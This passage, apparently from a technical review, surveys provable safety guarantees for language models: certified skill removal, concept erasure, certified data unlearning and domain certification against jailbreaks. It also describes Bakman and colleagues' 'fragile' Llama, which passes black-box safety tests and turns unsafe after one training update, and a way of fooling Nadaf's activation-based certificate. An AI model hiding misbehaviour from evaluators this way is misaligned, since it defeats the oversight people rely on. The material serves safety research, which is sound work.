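The tester should also keep the answers so that others can regrade them. Nadaf scored some answers from the injection and deletion experiments with a second rubric but did not calculate how often the two rubrics agreed. Because so many of the judge's scores are 20 or 30, a person should read a few hundred answers near those scores before anyone relies on a difference of a few percentage points.

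## Guarantees that can be proved

Nadaf's certificate is a set of measurements on one model at five doses. Nadaf predicts that an edit that removes a behaviour will give a slope ratio below 1, but nobody has proved that it must. A proof starts from stated assumptions and covers every case that meets them, including inputs that nobody tried. But the assumptions are usually strict, and often only small or simple models meet them. Researchers have proved guarantees about deleted skills, erased concepts, forgotten training data and off-topic text. None of these guarantees shows that reckless advice cannot return to a model like Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

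### Proving that a skill is absent

Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, prove that an edit removes one skill from a small network and preserves another. A skill here is an output that is positive on the right inputs, for example when a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks. To certify removal over a region $R$ of inputs, they prove that

$$g_A(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in R,$$

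where $g_A$ is the edited network's output for skill A. Their simplest networks use only linear steps and the function $\rho(z) = \max(0, z)$. A program called an SMT solver can therefore search the whole region exactly for an input on which the skill survives. If there is none, removal is proved, and otherwise the solver returns the surviving input.

One of their examples shows why a few doses can mislead. Three neurons have constant values of 1, 2 and 3 and feed the skill's output with weights 4, −4 and 2, and the output also has a constant −1. The edit subtracts a dose $s$ from each neuron before $\rho$ acts, so the output is

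$$-1 + 4\rho(1-s) - 4\rho(2-s) + 2\rho(3-s).$$

| Dose | Weight 4 | Weight −4 | Weight 2 | Output | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −8 | 6 | 1 | present |
| 1 | 0 | −4 | 4 | −1 | removed |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | present |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | removed |

Doses from 0.5 to 1.5 and doses of 2.5 or more certify removal, but doses between those ranges, such as 2, do not. Between doses of 1 and 2, the output rises again because the neuron with weight −4 loses its opposing effect twice as fast as the neuron with weight 2 loses its support. A tester who tried only doses of 1 and 3 would wrongly conclude that every dose between them also certifies removal.

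Uddin and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in a network with one hidden layer if every suppressed neuron has a non-negative weight into the skill's output. There is then a minimum dose, and every larger dose also works. Language models may not meet this condition, because the counterweights found in chat models oppose a signal much as the neuron with weight −4 does here. Nadaf's doses restore a behaviour instead of removing one, but the difficulty is the same. An onset dose describes the whole curve only if the margin keeps rising between and beyond the tested doses, which five readings can't establish.

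The researchers also prove that no finite set of tests chosen by a fixed rule can certify removal, even if each test depends on earlier answers. Any such set leaves a gap between test points, where three extra neurons can add a narrow spike, so that the network gives the same answers on every test but still has the skill. In one such network, the skill appeared to be removed at all 40,401 points of a grid, but the solver found it in a band 0.0006 wide. Ordinary training also produced three cases of this kind in 160 networks with four or five inputs. The proof does not cover testers who choose inputs at random, and they can at least put a probabilistic limit on what they missed.

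Even a proved removal can be a suppression in the sense used for reconstitution certificates. In one network with deliberately entangled skills, the edit provably kept the output at or below zero, but changing the forbidden input could move that output by up to 10 units, compared with 63 before the edit. Raising the output's constant term might therefore be enough to bring the skill back.

The exact method worked on a transformer with a residual stream of 8 numbers. A looser method, which computes guaranteed upper and lower limits on the output, worked on a two-layer transformer with a residual stream of 64. Both models are tiny compared with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The proofs also require a rule that decides whether the skill is present, and Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that real harmful capabilities have no such rule.

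Their guarantee covers small amounts of noise added to the token vectors, which amounts to an injection at the network's input. It does not cover retraining or sampled text. In the 64-wide model, removal provably survived noise of up to 0.0091 in any direction, but swapping a single token changes the input by at least 2.94. In principle, one could use the same method to prove that no injection at a later layer, up to a given dose, restores a skill. That would be the proved counterpart of Nadaf's test, but Uddin and colleagues did not attempt it.

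### Erasing a concept from linear readers

Other proofs concern what can be read from a model's activations. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues consider linear predictors, which guess a concept from an activation vector $x$ by computing $b + Wx$. They prove that the average activation is the same for every class of the concept exactly when no such predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy.

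The reason is that a linear predictor's average output for a class depends only on the class's average activation. Write $\mu_z$ for that average and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss. For a convex loss, the average loss is at least the loss at the average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(b + Wx, z) \mid z] \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(b + W\mu_z, z).$$

If all the $\mu_z$ are equal, the right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that ignores $x$.

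LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible average change to the activations:

$$r(x) = x - Q^{+} P\, Q\,(x - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $Q$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, and $Q^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. $P$ projects onto the directions that vary with the concept after rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, there is at most one such direction.

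A concept can still be detectable when the theorem holds, as an example with a single activation shows. Suppose the activation is always 0 when the concept is absent. When the concept is present, it is 1 in three quarters of cases and −3 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, but squaring the activation separates presence from absence perfectly. If presence and absence are equally common, a cut-off at 0.5 is right 87.5% of the time. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a linear rule with high accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC.

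Later layers are nonlinear, so they can turn a difference in spread back into a difference in averages. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an experiment that used LEACE to erase information about an image's background at layer 9 of DINOv2, a vision model, while all the model's weights could still be trained. A newly fitted linear probe (a small classifier trained on activations) then had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

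Recovery can be even faster. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), researchers erased a measure of how spread out an object looks. The share of its variation that a linear probe could explain fell from 90% to zero, then rose to 90.9% after the next attention step, compared with 91.2% without the erasure. The researchers could not tell whether the model had rebuilt the old representation or formed a different one.

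To cover later layers, Belrose and colleagues fit a new eraser at every layer in order, each on activations that the previous erasers have already changed. They did this in models of up to 30 billion parameters, so the guarantee applies to much larger models than the solver's proofs do. In the largest model, erasing the parts of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no effect. The guarantee still covers only linear readers at each layer. They conjecture that blocking every nonlinear reader without destroying other information is intractable, because a model could in principle store a concept in encrypted form. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reports that every method it tested for equalising the spread of the classes as well as their averages backfired.

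The layer-by-layer version has one advantage over Nadaf's edit, which lets through a vector injected along the erased direction. The layer-by-layer version acts on each layer's input, so it should cancel most of that vector. But LEACE doesn't guarantee anything about a model's output, and anyone with the weights can remove the erasers.

### Removing the influence of training data

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, compare an edited model with one that never saw the data in question. Let $A(D)$ be the model that a partly random training process produces from data $D$, and let $M$ be a procedure that removes the example $x$. The procedure achieves $\epsilon$-certified removal if, for every set $\mathcal{T}$ of possible models,

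$$e^{-\epsilon} \;\le\; \frac{P\big(M(A(D), D, x) \in \mathcal{T}\big)}{P\big(A(D \setminus x) \in \mathcal{T}\big)} \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, any outcome is at most about 10.5% more likely and at most about 9.5% less likely after removal than after training without the example.

Guo and colleagues explain that the two models' weights can be close and still differ in a revealing way. If a weight is exactly zero unless a certain example was in the training data, a removal procedure that leaves it tiny but not zero still reveals that the example was there. They therefore add a random term to the loss during the original training, which hides such traces. To remove an example, they take one Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate the weights that training without the example would have produced.

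This definition covers restoration better than the other guarantees, although Guo and colleagues were concerned with privacy, because $\mathcal{T}$ can be any set of models. It could be the set of models that reach 10% misaligned answers within 500 steps of a fixed retraining procedure. If a model that never saw the data has a 20% chance of being in that set, the edited model's chance is at most $0.2 \times e^{0.1}$, or about 22%. The same multiplier applies to sets defined by any injection, trigger or sampling test. A developer with such a guarantee would know that the removed data had not made the behaviour noticeably easier to restore.

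Removing training examples is still different from removing a behaviour. The carrier was in Qwen before Nadaf did any harmful training, so perfectly removing the harmful examples from a fine-tuned copy would only restore a model that already had the carrier. Other training data can also teach the same behaviour.

The proofs apply to linear models with a convex loss, which has a single lowest point. Guo and colleagues' method can use a deep network only to supply features to a linear model. The network must be trained on public data or with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect it. In one test on a million images, they accepted a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% so that the model could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining. Later researchers have kept the comparison with a retrained model. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without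 Access to Source Data* (2025) uses the same kind of definition, and Uddin and colleagues cite a 2025 certificate by Koloskova and colleagues for neural networks.

### Limiting the text that a system can produce

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don’t Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a limit on sampled text directly. They want a chatbot, such as one for medical questions, to stay on its subject however a user words the prompt. Their method, VALID, combines a general language model $L$ with a small guide model $G$ trained only on text about that subject. $L$ proposes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$, and the system returns the answer only if

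$$L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} G(y).$$

The setting $k$ controls how strict the system is. If the answer fails, $L$ proposes another, and after $T$ failures the system declines to answer.

The guarantee follows almost at once. On each attempt, the system either rejects $y$ or returns it with probability $L(y \mid x)$, which is then at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. With $T$ attempts, the probability of returning $y$ satisfies

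$$P(y \mid x) \le T \cdot 2^{kN} \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side because $G$ never receives it. The limit therefore holds for jailbreaks and for triggers nobody has thought of, and no list of test prompts could establish that.

The limit is more useful when the guide gives the answer a lower probability. For $k = 5$, one attempt and an answer of 20 tokens, the limit is $2^{100} \times 2^{-120}$, or about one in a million, if the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 64. If the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 32, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out.

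The limit also applies to only one exact text at a time. A million off-topic answers, each with a limit of one in a million, could together have a probability as high as 1. Adding up the limits over all forbidden answers is intractable, so Emde and colleagues report the highest limit among the answers in a test set. When they set this maximum to one in 100,000 for Llama-3-8B on medical questions, the system wrongly rejected 15% of medical answers. Its score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, and to 47.7% when the maximum was one in ten billion.

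Reckless medical advice is harder to guard against than off-topic text because it uses the same vocabulary as good advice. Emde and colleagues doubt that their guide could distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. The guide can also miss answers that are wrong only for a particular question, such as "once a year" when the question is about how often to shower rather than how often to file a tax return.

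Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, keep the same formula but start from a guide model pretrained on general language. They train it to give high scores to medical answers and low scores to others. Two versions of the method rejected off-topic answers more reliably than VALID and gave tighter limits, though each limit still applies to only one answer.

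The guarantee applies to the whole system, not to the weights of $L$ alone. A company could retrain $L$ and keep the same limit if it left the guide and the settings unchanged and the filter used the retrained model's probabilities. Anyone who downloads $L$ can run it without the filter, which removes the protection even if they don't retrain it.

### Why tests of answers cannot cover an update

The proof by Bakman and colleagues that black-box tests, which look only at a model's answers, cannot cover an update relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Suppose the last part of a network multiplies its input by two matrices, $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

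$$(W_2 A)(A^{-1} W_1)\,x = W_2 W_1 x,$$

so replacing $W_2$ with $W_2A$ and $W_1$ with $A^{-1}W_1$ leaves every answer unchanged. It does change the gradients, and therefore what the next training step does.

Suppose the matrices are single numbers, with $w_2 = w_1 = 1$ in one model and $w_2 = 10$ and $w_1 = 0.1$ in another. Both models return their input exactly, so no test of their outputs can tell them apart before training. One training step of size 0.1 on the example $x = 1$, $y = 2$, with half the squared error as the loss, changes the first model's weights to 1.1 and 1.1, so it returns 1.21 for an input of 1. The same step changes the second model's weights to 10.01 and 1.1, so it returns 11.01.

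With matrices there is enough freedom to choose the result. Let $e_i$ be the model's error on training example $x_i$, let $\bar{x} = \sum_i e_i x_i$, and let $S = AA^\top$. For any chosen input $x_0$, write $c = \bar{x}^\top x_0$, $p = W_1\bar{x}$ and $q = W_1 x_0$. After one step of size $\eta$, the output for $x_0$ is

$$f^+(x_0) = f(x_0) + \eta^2 c\, f(\bar{x}) - \eta\left(p^\top S^{-1} q + c\, W_2 S W_2^\top\right).$$

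$S$ appears only inside the brackets, so it affects the output after the update but not before it. Bakman and colleagues show that, for almost any training data and any chosen output, including a forbidden one, some $S$ makes the updated model produce that output. The main conditions are that the model makes some error on the data and that $\bar{x}$ is not at right angles to $x_0$. They also show that the number of forbidden answers that can be hidden grows in proportion to the layer's width. The proof sets no upper limit on the network's size, but it covers only updates to the last two layers with a squared-error loss.

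Their language models do not use this exact construction. They trained them to behave well before an update on 32 general instructions and badly after it. This table gives the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Data for the single update | Original model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 97.5 | 95.4 |
| The 32 instructions used in training | 97.3 | 8.5 |
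| Other instructions from the same dataset | 97.3 | 9.4 |
| A different instruction dataset | 98.7 | 22.3 |
| Mathematics problems | 97.5 | 92.3 |

The theorem does not cover white-box tests, which use the weights or activations. In the example with single numbers, reading the weights or computing a gradient would reveal the difference. In a short summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification must be based on the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after an update.

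Some white-box tests still have this problem. Nadaf's certificate, for example, uses activations but no gradients. Inside attention, information passes through the value and output matrices with no nonlinear step between them. Inserting $A$ and $A^{-1}$ there would leave the residual stream the same at every layer and every dose. The margins and the re-extracted carrier would also be the same, even though the modified model would respond differently to training than the original. The proof does not show how much misbehaviour could be hidden in attention this way, but Nadaf's test could not detect any of it.

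Reactivation training avoids this problem because it measures behaviour after an update, but it covers only the updates that the tester tries. The fragile Llama would have passed a test of one training step on mathematics problems, but failed badly after one step on ordinary instructions.
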